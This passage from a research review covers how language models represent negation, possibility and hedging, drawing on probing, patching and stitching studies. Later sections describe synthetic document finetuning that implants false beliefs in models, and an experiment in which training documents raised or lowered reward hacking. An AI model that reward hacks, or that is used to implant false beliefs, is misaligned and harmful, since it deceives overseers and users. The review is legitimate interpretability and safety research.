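Levinstein and Herrmann had reported that probes that seemed to detect truthfulness stopped working on statements containing "not". Marks and Tegmark (2023) investigated this failure in *The Geometry of Truth*. They wrote simple statements about cities, translations and numbers, and recorded the vectors of Meta's LLaMA-2 models at the full stop, where patching suggested that information about the whole statement collects. In the early layers of the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction from false to true for affirmative city statements was opposite to the direction for negated ones. The two directions were at right angles further on, and lined up in later layers. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the model first computes something like "close association" and later a more abstract property that agrees with truth in both kinds of sentence.

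Negated statements also help rule out the idea that truth probes only detect plausible text. For the largest LLaMA-2 model, the correlation between a statement's truth and its probability was 0.85 for affirmative city statements, but −0.63 for negated city statements and −0.89 for negated translations. The model predicts "France" after "The city of Paris is not in", just as it would without the "not". Probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on some of these negated datasets. Training truth probes on both affirmative and negated city statements improved their performance, mainly on negated translations.

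Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler turned these observations into a two-dimensional account in 2024. In their model, the vector of a statement is roughly

h = μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P

where μ is the average for statements of that topic and polarity, τ is 1 for true and −1 for false, and p is 1 for affirmative and −1 for negated. The product τp is 1 for both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", so the last term behaves like association. On this account, anyone who wants to detect truth can fit both directions and read only t_G.

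### A fault of the probe, the model or the layer?

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, disputed that the probes were to blame for the failure to generalize from affirmative to negated statements. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about each of six topics, such as animals, inventors and chemical symbols, and tested them on the negated versions. They measured the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. An AUC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means every false statement scores higher than every true one.

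The probes failed on every topic in Llama-2-7B. They succeeded on four topics in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B, and all six in its post-trained version. In the more capable models, the four kinds of probe did about equally well, so Bao and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency is in the models. But they counted any AUC above 0.5 as a success, which is a lenient threshold, and tested each model at only one layer.

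How well a truth probe handles negation depends heavily on the layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of the post-trained Llama-3.1-8B. From layer 4, a probe trained on affirmative statements about cities was almost perfect on other affirmative statements. On negated statements, its AUC was close to 0 from layer 4 to layer 10 and became good only in the middle layers. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variance and t_G for about 10%. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues used, each accounted for about 33%, and in later layers t_G accounted for more than t_P.

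The two-dimensional picture therefore seems to describe an intermediate stage of a change across layers. This also weakens the comparison between models, since Bao and colleagues probed Llama-3.1-8B at layers 12 and 13, in the middle of this change. The model might have succeeded on some of the topics it failed if they had probed it a few layers later. Poulis and colleagues describe the early probes as capturing sentence polarity, but a marker for "not" couldn't separate true from false affirmative statements, whereas association could.

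They also found that putting "Is the following correct?" before statements of simple city facts made the truth directions almost perpendicular to those from the bare statements. A probe fitted while a model reads text may therefore miss what the model computes when someone asks it a question.

The same conflict between truth and association appears in a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, calculated t_A, t_N, t_G and t_P for this model. Halfway through its 28 layers, t_A had an AUC of 0.981 on affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones, while t_G reached 0.954 on the negated ones. The cosine between t_A and t_N was −0.415. In the two-number example, that cosine would make association about 1.6 times as strong as truth.

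Vicidomini then searched for the direction along which true and false sentences differed most, without telling the algorithm which sentences were negated. The result was almost exactly t_P (a cosine of 0.959) and only weakly aligned with t_G (0.157). This is what one would expect if association is the stronger signal, and it shows that the largest difference between true and false sentences may not be truth. Still, t_G worked well, so the model did represent the truth of negated statements, but more weakly than association. These polarity results come from this one model.

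t_G works even better in a larger model, Qwen3-32B. *Social Priors* (2026), a study of how descriptions of AI users affect a model's trust and cooperation, used t_G as a truth probe and reports an AUC of 1.0 within affirmative statements and also within negated ones. Association can't produce that result, so this model must have combined the facts with the negation. The same fixed direction still had an AUC of 0.94 to 1.00 on other statements after the researchers finetuned the model in 15 different ways.

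### When the answers don't follow

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compares what probes can read from a model with the model's answers. Laubrock tested six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, along with their post-trained versions, on 748 pairs of true and false negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" (Bokaro is in India). Each model had to answer "True" or "False", and the score for a statement was the log-probability of "True" minus that of "False".

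Laubrock reports the results as d′, a measure of sensitivity from the psychology of perception:

d′ = √2 × z(AUC)

The function z turns a probability into a position on the standard normal curve, so 0.5 becomes 0. A model that scores true and false statements alike has a d′ of 0, and a negative d′ means it tends to score false statements higher. With 748 pairs, the highest d′ the method can give is 4.54. A d′ of 0.80 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.71, and −0.88 to about 0.27.

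The d′ score is useful because it ignores a model's general leaning toward one answer. The base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus answered "False" to nearly everything, which would have made them right about half the time. Their d′ scores show whether they leaned less toward "False" when a statement was true. OLMo 2 did, but only slightly, while Apertus leaned more toward "False" when a statement was true.

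| Model | Answers, base | Answers after the first stage of post-training | Answers, fully post-trained | Probe, base | Probe, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | not released | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.34 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.36 | 3.10 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 | not released | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 3.77 | 3.80 | 4.54 | 4.31 |
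| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | not released | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |

The probes scored at or near the maximum in every model, before and after post-training. The answers of four base models scored far lower, and post-training fixed this. For OLMo 2 and Apertus, the first stage of post-training, supervised finetuning on example conversations, was enough. The Gemma figures are less certain, because the base models put only 18% and 25% of their probability on the two answer words. The Qwen3 and OLMo 3 base models already answered well, and OLMo 3 got slightly worse after post-training.

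OLMo 2 and Apertus judged affirmative city statements almost perfectly at every stage, so ignorance of geography can't explain their difficulty with negated ones. Post-training changed the answers much less on affirmative statements about more varied facts. On these, the base version of OLMo 2 had a d′ of 1.79 in its answers and 2.15 in the probe, so little of the information the probe found was missing from the answers. The gap between probe and answer is therefore not a general feature of these models. This would be consistent with *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026), whose full title includes the answer "Mostly Not".

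### Had the base models really combined the fact and the "not"?

Laubrock takes the probes' perfect scores to show that the models represented the truth of negated sentences. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the main probe was trained on negated statements and tested only on them. It could score just as well on a model that encoded which cities and countries belong together but did not process the "not".

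Laubrock also took a probe trained on affirmative city statements and applied it to negated ones. In the base models, the probe tended to rank false negated statements above true ones, with a d′ of −1.28 in OLMo 2 and −1.43 in Apertus. After supervised finetuning, the same test gave 0.69 and 3.05, respectively. Laubrock interprets this to mean that the base models' general truth direction encoded association and ignored negation, and that their answers may have followed it, though the study didn't check this statement by statement.

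The base models may have represented the negated statement's truth despite the backward ranking. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a probe trained on affirmative statements also failed, but t_G still worked. OLMo 2's answers were slightly better than chance on negated statements and nearly perfect on affirmative ones, so it must have combined fact and negation to some degree. A probe trained on both kinds of statement would be a better test. For now, the safest conclusion is that these two base models represented the fact and the negation, and perhaps weakly represented the right answer. The evidence is clearer for the base versions of Qwen3 and OLMo 3, which judged the negated statements perfectly and also did well on affirmative ones. They couldn't have done both without combining fact and negation.

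### Where post-training makes the repair

Laubrock located the repair in two ways, one of which was model stitching, which joins the lower layers of one version of a model to the upper layers of another. This can work without adjustment because both versions started from the same pretrained weights. OLMo 2 and Apertus each have 32 layers. When the first 8 layers came from the base model and the rest from the finetuned one, the answers stayed good. When the first 16 came from the base model, the repair disappeared, and d′ fell to 0.38 in OLMo 2 and −0.94 in Apertus. The decisive changes are therefore mostly in layers 9 to 16.

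Activation patching then traced the difference to the words after the statement in the prompt. The prompt gave the question, then the statement, then an instruction to answer with one word and the cue "Answer:". Laubrock copied the finetuned model's vectors for the words after the statement into the base model at layer 16. This repaired the base model completely, raising d′ from 0.63 to 3.26 in OLMo 2 and from −0.87 to 4.15 in Apertus, the maximum for the 300 pairs in this test.

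The models differed in earlier layers. In OLMo 2, the repair appeared first in the vectors of the statement. Copying only these vectors at layer 12 transferred 82% of the improvement, even though all later layers belonged to the base model. By layer 20, copying them had no effect, because the information had moved to the words after the statement. In Apertus, copying the statement's vectors never transferred more than 23% of the improvement, while copying the vectors of the words after it transferred 96% by layer 10.

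The OLMo 2 result fits the suspicion that the base model had not properly combined the fact with the "not". Its later layers could use a good representation of a negated statement once they received one, so late attention heads that favor the shortcut, like those Zhou and colleagues found in Llama, can't have been the main obstacle. Laubrock repeated the test with the statement before the question, so the model read it without knowing the task. The finetuned statement vectors in OLMo 2 still transferred 75% of the repair at layer 12. So finetuning had changed how this model represents negated statements in general, and the fault was not just in the readout. In Apertus, the readout seems more likely to be at fault, because the change arises mainly at the words where the model prepares its answer. This is uncertain, because those words have already gathered information from the statement in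 earlier layers, and patching them moves that information too.

In two Gemma models, copying the statement's vectors from the post-trained version to the base version transferred at most 19% of the repair in the 4-billion-parameter model and at most 45% in the larger one. But in the smaller model, copying the base version's statement vectors into the post-trained version almost eliminated the repair. In the larger model, the question and instruction before the statement carried 90% of the repair at layer 16 of 48. In all four models, the words after the statement carry the repair from about the middle of the network onward.

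### Why did post-training help?

Practice at judging whether statements are true or false may explain the repair. Laubrock found 2,685 requests for such judgments among about 939,000 conversations in OLMo 2's finetuning data. A sample from Apertus's data suggested roughly 2,300 such requests in total, often about mathematical statements and often including negations. This is only a correlation, however, and the same data contain many other tasks that reward careful reading, any of which could have produced the repair.

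Post-training doesn't improve every kind of judgment. When Laubrock asked the same models whether German texts came from a human or an AI, post-training lowered d′ by 0.34 on average, and a search of the finetuning data found no examples of that task. To test whether examples matter, Laubrock finetuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus 1,994 correctly labeled news texts. On new news texts, d′ rose to 4.28, from −0.30 with the conversations alone. On short chat messages it fell to −0.58, apparently because the model applied clues from news writing that indicate the opposite in chats. So a small amount of training can improve or worsen how a model answers from information it already has. A similar experiment with negated statements would be needed to show that true-or-false practice repaired models' judgments of them.

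### From readable to used

Even a probe that passes the test on both affirmative and negated statements shows only that information about their truth is available in the model. To test whether the model uses this information, Marks and Tegmark added a truth direction to the vectors of false statements and checked whether the model then labeled them "TRUE". On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model became as confident in the false statements as it is in true ones. In LLaMA-2-13B, a direction derived from affirmative statements about cities scored 0.77, and one derived from both affirmative and negated statements scored 0.85. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the scores were 0.58 and 0.81. Including negated statements may have helped by removing some of the association from the direction.

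This doesn't prove that models use a representation of truth to judge negated statements, for two reasons. First, the altered statements were all affirmative claims about what Spanish words mean. Second, pushing along a direction that separated likely from unlikely text also changed answers, scoring 0.70 in the smaller model and 0.68 in the larger one, although probes built on that direction were poor at telling true from false. An effect on answers therefore doesn't show that a direction represents truth.

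Laubrock tried something similar with negated statements, shifting the vector at the answer position along the direction that separates true statements from false ones. In the finetuned versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, this moved the answers the right way, and by more than shifts along random directions did. In the base versions it didn't. This fits the idea that finetuning connected the answer to the truth of the statement. But Laubrock treats the result only as a consistency check, because the vector at the answer position already largely contains the answer the model is about to give, so shifting it from "false" toward "true" would change the answer almost by definition.

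A better test swaps one specific piece of information and predicts how the model's answer should change. *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (2026) does this for a related task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. It hypothesizes that a model combines two factors: whether the sentences describe the same event, and whether they have the same polarity. "The bridge is not closed" contradicts "The bridge is closed" because the event is the same but the polarity differs. Two sentences that both deny the closure agree. The researchers looked for parts of Qwen3-8B's vectors that correspond to these factors and exchanged them between examples. If the model uses the part that encodes relative polarity, replacing "same" with "different" should change its answer from "follows" to "contradicts".

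The identified parts transferred at least partly to other forms of negation and to a standard collection of sentence pairs. The intervention gives more direct evidence of use than a probe, because it has to produce a particular wrong answer. It also avoids the problem of association with known facts, since the model can compare two sentences about a bridge without any facts about the bridge.

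## How do models represent possibility, hypothesis and doubt?

A lost "may" is harder to catch than a lost "not", which usually turns a right answer into a wrong one. Someone who reads "The bridge may be unsafe" and concludes that it is unsafe could be right, and their only mistake is being too sure. The word "modality" can also be confusing, because people use it both for how plausible an event is and for whether a sentence marks the event as possible, supposed or uncertain.

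| | Asserted | Marked as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary event | Someone chilled a drink using ice. | Someone may have chilled a drink using ice. |
| Impossible event | Someone chilled a drink using fire. | Someone may have chilled a drink using fire. |

Each row describes a different event, and only the operator changes across the columns. A model could use what it has learned about drinks and fire to tell the rows apart perfectly, even if "may" had no effect on it.

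### A direction for plausibility

In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) used four categories of event: probable (chilling a drink using ice), improbable (using snow), impossible (using fire) and inconceivable (using yesterday). An impossible event breaks a law of nature, while an inconceivable one makes too little sense to be possible in any world.

They took pairs of sentences that differ only in the detail that changes the category, and recorded the model's vector at each final full stop. A modal difference vector is the average difference within the pairs. For probable and impossible events, it is

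v = mean of (r_probable − r_impossible)

where r is the vector at the full stop. To classify a new pair, they scored both sentences along v, and counted the one with the higher score as the more probable. Truth directions come from the same kind of subtraction. The researchers computed a separate vector for each of the six pairings of categories, and chose the layer for each by testing on held-out pairs.

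They then tested the vectors on three other collections, whose sentences were odd for different reasons. The original impossible events broke laws of physics, but the new ones included someone about to be born with two wings. The original inconceivable sentences misused abstract nouns, while the new ones included "The laptop bought the teacher." In models with at least two billion parameters, the vectors classified pairs as well as the probability of the whole sentence did, and sometimes far better. Classifying by probability fails when a senseless sentence contains related words. "The scientific research was funded by the microscope" is nonsense and "funded by the traveler" is merely unusual, but "microscope" is more closely related to "research." The vectors classified such pairs reliably. In smaller models the results were mixed, and probability was better for distinguishing probable events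 from inconceivable ones.

Lepori and colleagues found that the distinctions appear in a consistent order across models of increasing size, the layers of a model, and the training of OLMo-2-7B. Models first separate inconceivable events from the rest, then probable events from impossible ones, then probable from improbable, and finally improbable from impossible. Young children also have trouble telling the improbable from the impossible.

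The vectors also track human disagreement. Lepori and colleagues scored each sentence along three of them and fitted a simple statistical model to predict how a group of people would classify it. Only 5% of people thought it possible to clean a cloud. The prediction was 9% from Gemma-2-9B's vectors and 57% from sentence probability. For staying awake for five days, 53% of people said it was possible and the vectors predicted 67%. The vectors did less well on staying awake for five years, predicting 25% when only 5% of people said it was possible, but sentence probability was further off at 60%.

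The researchers report what they call preliminary evidence that the vectors affect what a model writes. When they added the vector for inconceivable events to Gemma-2-2B's internal vectors, its suggestions for what someone fixed the car with changed from tools to "smile" and "team". After the same kind of intervention, Llama-3.2-3B still wrote that someone hit a ball with a bat.

These experiments compare different events and never compare an event with the same event marked as possible, so modal difference vectors are much stronger evidence about plausibility than about operators such as "may". Someone could fit a similar vector to the columns of the table, but it might only detect the word "may". A more convincing vector would also work on "perhaps" and "it is unclear whether", and would give the same result for ice and fire.

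### If cats were vegetarians

Tests of supposition measure the operator's effect more directly. Li, Yu and Ettinger (2023), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, gave five models sentences such as "If cats were vegetarians, people would love them" and compared the probabilities of "cabbages" and "fish" as the food families would give their cats. On more than 10,000 generated items, GPT-3 gave the word that fitted the supposition a higher probability 71.3% of the time. When the first sentence instead stated that cats are carnivores, it gave "cabbages" or its equivalent the higher probability only 2.5% of the time.

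The word "vegetarians" makes "cabbages" more likely whether or not an "if" comes before it, so this result doesn't by itself show that the model is reasoning from the supposition rather than from real-world facts. Li and colleagues therefore kept the supposition and began the second sentence with "In reality", which makes "fish" correct again.

| Model | Prefers "cabbages" within the supposition (should be high) | Prefers "cabbages" after "In reality" (should be low) |
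|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 53.7% | 51.9% |
| BERT | 34.2% | 39.4% |
| RoBERTa | 61.4% | 57.3% |
| MPNet | 66.9% | 58.1% |
| GPT-3 | 71.3% | 28.0% |

Only GPT-3 returned to reality substantially, and the effect was much weaker (from 68.8% to 56.2%) on a smaller set of items from a psychology experiment.

The last experiment replaced the cats with "pets", whose diet a model can't know in advance. "If the pets were vegetarians" implies that they aren't, so people feed them fish. "Because the pets are vegetarians" implies that people feed them cabbages. GPT-3 preferred "fish" in 47.6% of cases after "if" and 32.2% after "because", so the operator had some effect. Without any first sentence, however, it preferred "fish" in 73.8% of cases. The "if" sentence therefore made GPT-3 prefer "fish" much less often, even though it implied that the pets were not vegetarians. Its content affected the prediction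 despite the operator, much as "amphibian" still favors "frog" after "not".

### Reading "might have" as "did"

*LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge* (Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty, 2024) removed the influence of prior knowledge by using texts about invented subjects. One text read "The Zogloxians might have fought for women's rights", and the question was what the Zogloxians fought for. The text doesn't settle this, so the correct answer was "None". There were 50 such items for each operator, and the models tested included GPT-3.5, GPT-4, LLaMA 2 and Mixtral.

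All the models scored almost perfectly when the text asserted the claim, and most did well with "did not". Their scores fell sharply with "might have" and with counterfactual conditionals, and scores for "unlikely" were generally in between. In 94.64% of its errors on texts with an operator, ChatGPT answered as though the operator weren't there.

When the texts were about real things, the plausibility of a claim affected whether the models withheld an answer. Bigos is a Polish stew, and the models were worse at withholding an answer after "Bigos could have been a stew" than after the equivalent sentence about an invented dish. Most were better at withholding one after "Bigos could have been a cake". Basmov and colleagues think that these models often correctly declined to answer because the text conflicted with what they had learned, not because of "could have". A test that used only false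 claims would have overstated how well the models read "could have".

The answer format may explain some of the errors. The models could copy a phrase from the text or answer "None", but they had no way to answer "possibly women's rights". Someone who had to choose might reasonably give the only candidate. But the format doesn't explain the errors on counterfactuals. Saying that the Zogloxians "would have fought" for women's rights if they had belonged to a progressive society naturally implies that they didn't.

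The researchers also told the models to rely only on the text, and then asked them whether the text contained evidence for their answer. If a model said no, the researchers changed its answer to "None". Each step improved most models' scores but did not close the gap between hypothetical and plain statements. So at least some of the information about the operator was available when the models first answered, and they did not use it. This suggests that part of the problem is in the readout.

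All the models in these two studies date from 2023 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to current systems. Jang and colleagues found, using altered puzzles, that later models can still override a condition they have read. Reading "might have" as "did" is a different mistake, and their result doesn't show how often current models make it.

### "I think it's" and "Wikipedia says it's"

A hedge can also introduce a model's own answer. Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023), in *Navigating the Grey Area*, added 50 openings such as "I think it's" and "I'm certain it's" after trivia questions, so that a prompt might end "What is the capital of France? I think it's". Answers that began "I'm certain it's" were right less often than answers that began with a hedge, the opposite of what we would expect if models treated these phrases as people are supposed to.

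| Opening of the answer | GPT-3 (davinci) | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Stresses certainty ("I'm certain it's") | 39.2% | 79.3% |
| Hedges ("It could be") | 46.8% | 82.2% |
| Presupposes the answer ("We realize it's") | 34.7% | 77.1% |
| Doesn't presuppose the answer | 46.8% | 82.1% |
| Indicates where the information came from ("Wikipedia says it's") | 44.9% | 82.0% |
| Doesn't indicate where it came from | 43.3% | 79.9% |

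Certainty affected GPT-4 in the same direction, but less. A single phrase could also change accuracy substantially. On questions about capital cities, GPT-3 was right 14% of the time after "We realize it's" and every time after many other openings.

The researchers looked for an explanation in the Pile, a large public collection of training text. In its section from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, "I'm sure" and "It must be" appear 280 times per million words in questions and 104 times in answers. "It could be" and "Maybe it's" appear 222 times in questions and 436 times in answers. People asking for help write things like "I'm sure it's a simple error", while those who know the answer often hedge out of politeness. A model trained on such text might therefore learn to associate "maybe" with better answers.

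Accuracy generally fell when the researchers changed "I'm 90% sure" to "I'm 100% sure". Of 100 examples of "100%" from the Pile, 44 were negated, as in "I'm not 100% sure", and only 3 expressed complete certainty.

On this explanation, a hedge works mainly as a clue to the kind of text the model is continuing, and not necessarily as a measure of how much confidence the content deserves. The gain from "Wikipedia says it's" fits this explanation, since nobody had consulted Wikipedia and the phrase added no information about the answer. But the evidence from the counts is only correlational, and the Pile stands in for OpenAI's training text, which is not public. The researchers did rule out the simple alternative that accuracy depends on how predictable an opening is, since the two had almost no correlation (−0.03).

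### The hedges that models write themselves

Models also hedge their own statements, and these hedges would be informative if they appeared mostly where the model was likely to be wrong. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, tested this in five open models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b. They asked 142 factual questions in full, and again with an essential detail missing, as in "Of which tribe was this chief?" When the detail was missing, the models asked for clarification or declined to answer about a third of the time, and guessed the rest of the time.

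Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for unhedged ones, but hedges were so rare that 75.3% of the wrong answers had none. Using the wording to rank answers by risk gave an AUC of 0.56, barely better than chance. When a missing detail had forced the models to guess, 27.3% of their wrong answers contained a hedge, compared with 22.3% when the question was complete, a difference that could be due to chance. The instructions asked for concise answers, which may have discouraged hedging.

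Perhaps a model has its own consistent usage that differs from ours, so that its "perhaps" reliably means something like 80%. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, allowed for this. They estimated a model's confidence in a sentence s by asking the same question K more times:

confidence(s) = 1 − (number of new answers that contradict s) / K

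If 3 of 10 new answers contradict the sentence, its confidence is 0.7. The value of a hedge such as "perhaps" is the average confidence of the model's sentences that contain it. This measures consistency, not truth, because a model can repeat the same mistake ten times.

The researchers computed these values for 13 models on 11 datasets. Within a dataset, the values were fairly dependable. For GPT-5, a hedge's value differed from the confidence of new sentences containing it by 0.11 on average. When the researchers applied the values from one dataset to another, the difference rose to 0.26. Gemini 3.1 Pro had smaller differences (0.08 and 0.12), but its hedges all had similar values, so the small differences don't mean that it distinguished well between them.

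Most models ranked their hedges in a similar order from dataset to dataset when Liu and Cohan counted the absence of a hedge as one of the options. For Qwen3-32B the average rank correlation was 0.88, where 1 would mean the same order every time. Without that option, it fell to 0.27. For Gemini 2.5 Flash it fell from 0.86 to 0.39. These models seem to express the difference between hedging and not hedging much more consistently than the difference between "probably" and "possibly".

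Within a single task, even the finer differences between expressions of confidence can be useful. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) describes a question-answering system in which part of the answer states what the model knows, "as far as I know". With a Qwen model, these claims were right 79.9% of the time when it wrote that it was confident, 41.7% when it wrote something like "likely", and 28.3% when it wrote something like "possibly". A Llama model showed the same order. But the Qwen model used no such word in 67% of its answers, and 58.7% of those were right.

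Post-training may be one reason why hedges are scarce. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) compared older GPT and LLaMA-2 models before and after training on human feedback. The models expressed uncertainty more often than certainty before this training, and less often afterwards. Such training usually relies on a reward model, a second network that scores answers as people would. One public reward model gave an average score of 4.03 to plain statements, 0.82 to emphatic ones and −1.86 to hedged ones. The preference was much weaker in the human judgments behind it, where hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the preferred ones. The reward model might therefore have turned a small human preference against hedges into a strong penalty. Post-training corrected some models' judgments of negated sentences, but it may have made other models worse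 at expressing doubt.

### What training on an uncertain claim leaves behind

Further training can improve a model's hedging. Chaudhry et al. (2025), in *Finetuning Language Models to Emit Linguistic Expressions of Uncertainty*, trained models on their own answers, with expressions of uncertainty added to match the models' confidence. The trained models' hedges closely matched how often their answers were right, especially when an answer made a single claim. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes a similar method that, for example, adds "It is possible" to answers with a confidence between 0.40 and 0.55. The method is meant to teach the model to hedge without changing what it asserts.

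Models can also learn to use such markers during their original training. *It's All Training* (2026) describes models trained on synthetic text in which symbols flag individual claims as confident or uncertain. When most of the symbols in a model's written reasoning marked uncertainty, its output was less accurate and made fewer claims. The exception was the smallest model (56 million parameters), whose accuracy stayed at 0.17 even though it made slightly fewer claims.

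In the two finetuning methods, the hedge describes the model's uncertainty about an answer it already tends to give. In a training sentence such as "The bridge may be unsafe", the hedge instead expresses the writer's doubt about a claim that is new to the model. There is little evidence on what a model retains from such sentences, and the closest experiments vary something other than the hedge.

Slocum and colleagues studied what makes synthetic document finetuning effective. They began with poor documents, which supported the false claim only vaguely, contradicted parts of the story around it, and contained obvious signs of being generated, such as "[Name Here]". They then had a language model revise the documents to improve different features. Stating the claim directly and keeping the documents consistent did more to implant it than making them look realistic. So the way a text states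 a claim affects what the model learns. But vague support differs from a clear statement of doubt, because a vague document may give the model less practice at predicting the claim, whereas "The bridge may be unsafe" spells out the whole content.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) comes closer to training on a supposition. Its training documents treat a claim as true, but each one follows a list of facts that includes the claim, and the model isn't trained to predict the list. The model should therefore learn to write as if the listed facts were true. This training worked better than giving an ordinary model the facts in a prompt, but the trained model gave up the claims more easily when challenged than models trained on the claims outright. To find out whether the model learned to treat the training claims as true only when they are listed, one would have to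 ask about them without the list.

A direct test of "may" is harder to score than a test of "not". Some rise in the belief rate after training on "The bridge may be unsafe" is reasonable, since the sentence gives a reader some cause for concern. The rate can also be the same for a model that always answers "It may be unsafe" and one that answers "unsafe" half the time and "safe" the other half, even though only the first has kept the operator. It would help to train another copy on "The bridge may be safe". Both sentences leave the question open, so the two copies should give similar answers if they learned the "may" and contradict each other if they learned only the content.

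## What does a model learn from text that denies or corrects a claim?

When training on a denial raises a model's belief in the denied claim, the increase is hard to interpret without knowing how much a plain assertion would have raised that belief. Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) provides that comparison.

### How well plain assertion works

Slocum and colleagues tested SDF with 24 false claims. In most experiments, they trained a separate copy of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on each claim. They began with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim was true, including evidence for it and its consequences. A language model used this description to list types of document that world might contain, such as news articles and textbooks, then wrote and revised many examples of each. The researchers trained on 40,000 of these documents, averaging about 500 tokens. They mixed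 in 40,000 ordinary web pages, which made the model less likely to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations.

Some claims were about events after the model's original training data ended, for example that Indonesia had withdrawn its application to join the BRICS group of countries. Others misstated earlier events or got technical matters subtly wrong, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. The "egregious" claims contradicted basic knowledge, for example by saying that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

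Models typically came to believe a claim after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. Egregious claims needed more documents and more varied ones, and belief in them was still rising at 40,000. When the amount of training was fixed but 2,000 documents were repeated instead of using 40,000 different ones, belief in one egregious claim fell from 80% to 50%, while belief in the more plausible claims hardly changed. The best predictor of belief in a claim was the probability that the original model gave to the false answer in multiple-choice questions, which accounted for about 60% of the variation between claims on most tests.

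The implanted claims affected answers to questions that didn't mention them. For instance, a model trained on the false baking temperature could use it when estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Longer reasoning didn't help much. Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, switched between the true and false claims partway through its reasoning in at most about 10% of cases, and when the false claims were more plausible, it more often switched from the true claim to the false one.

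There is also internal evidence from a probe that Slocum and colleagues trained on general knowledge. It mostly classified the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false, except when the claims were egregious. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* used a different readout, which measures how strongly a model internally flags a statement as false. It averaged 0.534 for a false claim in the original model and 0.006 after SDF on that claim. Finetuning did not completely break the readout, since the trained models still scored 0.324 on false claims from other models' training.

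*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns against assuming that SDF has produced a belief in any particular case, because the model may be playing a role or may answer differently in another context. Still, training on text that asserts a claim works well enough to be a baseline for judging the effect of text that denies it.

### Documents that begin by saying they are false

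Slocum and colleagues also added a disclaimer to the top of every training document, describing the document as "inserted into LLM training data to make them believe something false". A longer version of the disclaimer also summarised the claim and pointed out which parts were untrue.

Training on documents with disclaimers reduced the models' belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on their belief in the others. A more conspicuous label, which called the text a fake document from "Makebelievistan", didn't change this. When the researchers instead put such documents in the prompt and asked whether they were trustworthy, the models easily detected the disclaimer and identified the documents as false.

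The result for disclaimers is strong evidence that training can lose a particular kind of operator, one that appears once and has to govern several hundred tokens of confident assertion. The model repeatedly practices predicting the claim in sentences that don't themselves contain "not" or "false". The result may not carry over to sentences like "The minister denied that the bridge is unsafe", where the operator is right next to the content and has to govern only a few words. A belief rate also can't show whether the trained models had stored the disclaimer and failed to use it.

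An instruction that listed the false facts, called them false, and told the model to pretend that they were true did work as a label. When Slocum and colleagues trained models on conversations with this instruction and then removed it, the models no longer treated the claims as true. The researchers suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role and left its ordinary answers alone. It can't be the whole explanation that the model copied the claims from the instruction instead of storing them, because the longer disclaimer also summarised the claim and training on those documents still implanted it. In documents rather than conversations, an instruction to pretend prevented belief only for the egregious claims.

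### "Never" against "always"

Training on other documents that deny something has moved models in the intended direction. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues generated two sets of documents about Anthropic's model Claude. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that violates the intent of the request. One set was consistent with the statement that Claude will "ALWAYS" reward hack when it can, and the other with the statement that it will "NEVER" do so. Neither set demonstrated reward hacking, and both used related words about equally often. If models learned only which words go with Claude, both sets should have made reward hacking more common.

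| Model and measure | Before | After "always" documents | After "never" documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| XL, responses that reward hack | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Haiku, responses that reward hack | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| XL, reasoning about how to get reward | 0.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| Haiku, reasoning about how to get reward | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.3% |

XL is the largest of a series of internal models, and there were exceptions among the others. The "always" documents didn't increase reward hacking in one of them, and the "never" documents didn't reduce it in the smallest, which had trouble giving coherent answers. The researchers present the work as preliminary.

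The "never" documents lowered reward hacking but slightly raised reasoning about reward. The model may have learned the content of these documents but lost the "never". Hu and colleagues offer another explanation, that some of the documents discussed maximising reward in order to say that following the user's intent is the best way to do it.

These documents also described Claude as aiming above all to fulfil the user's intent. A model could become less likely to reward hack by learning that positive description, without learning anything from "never". The same problem affects the next experiment even more.

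### Arson and the Australian bushfires

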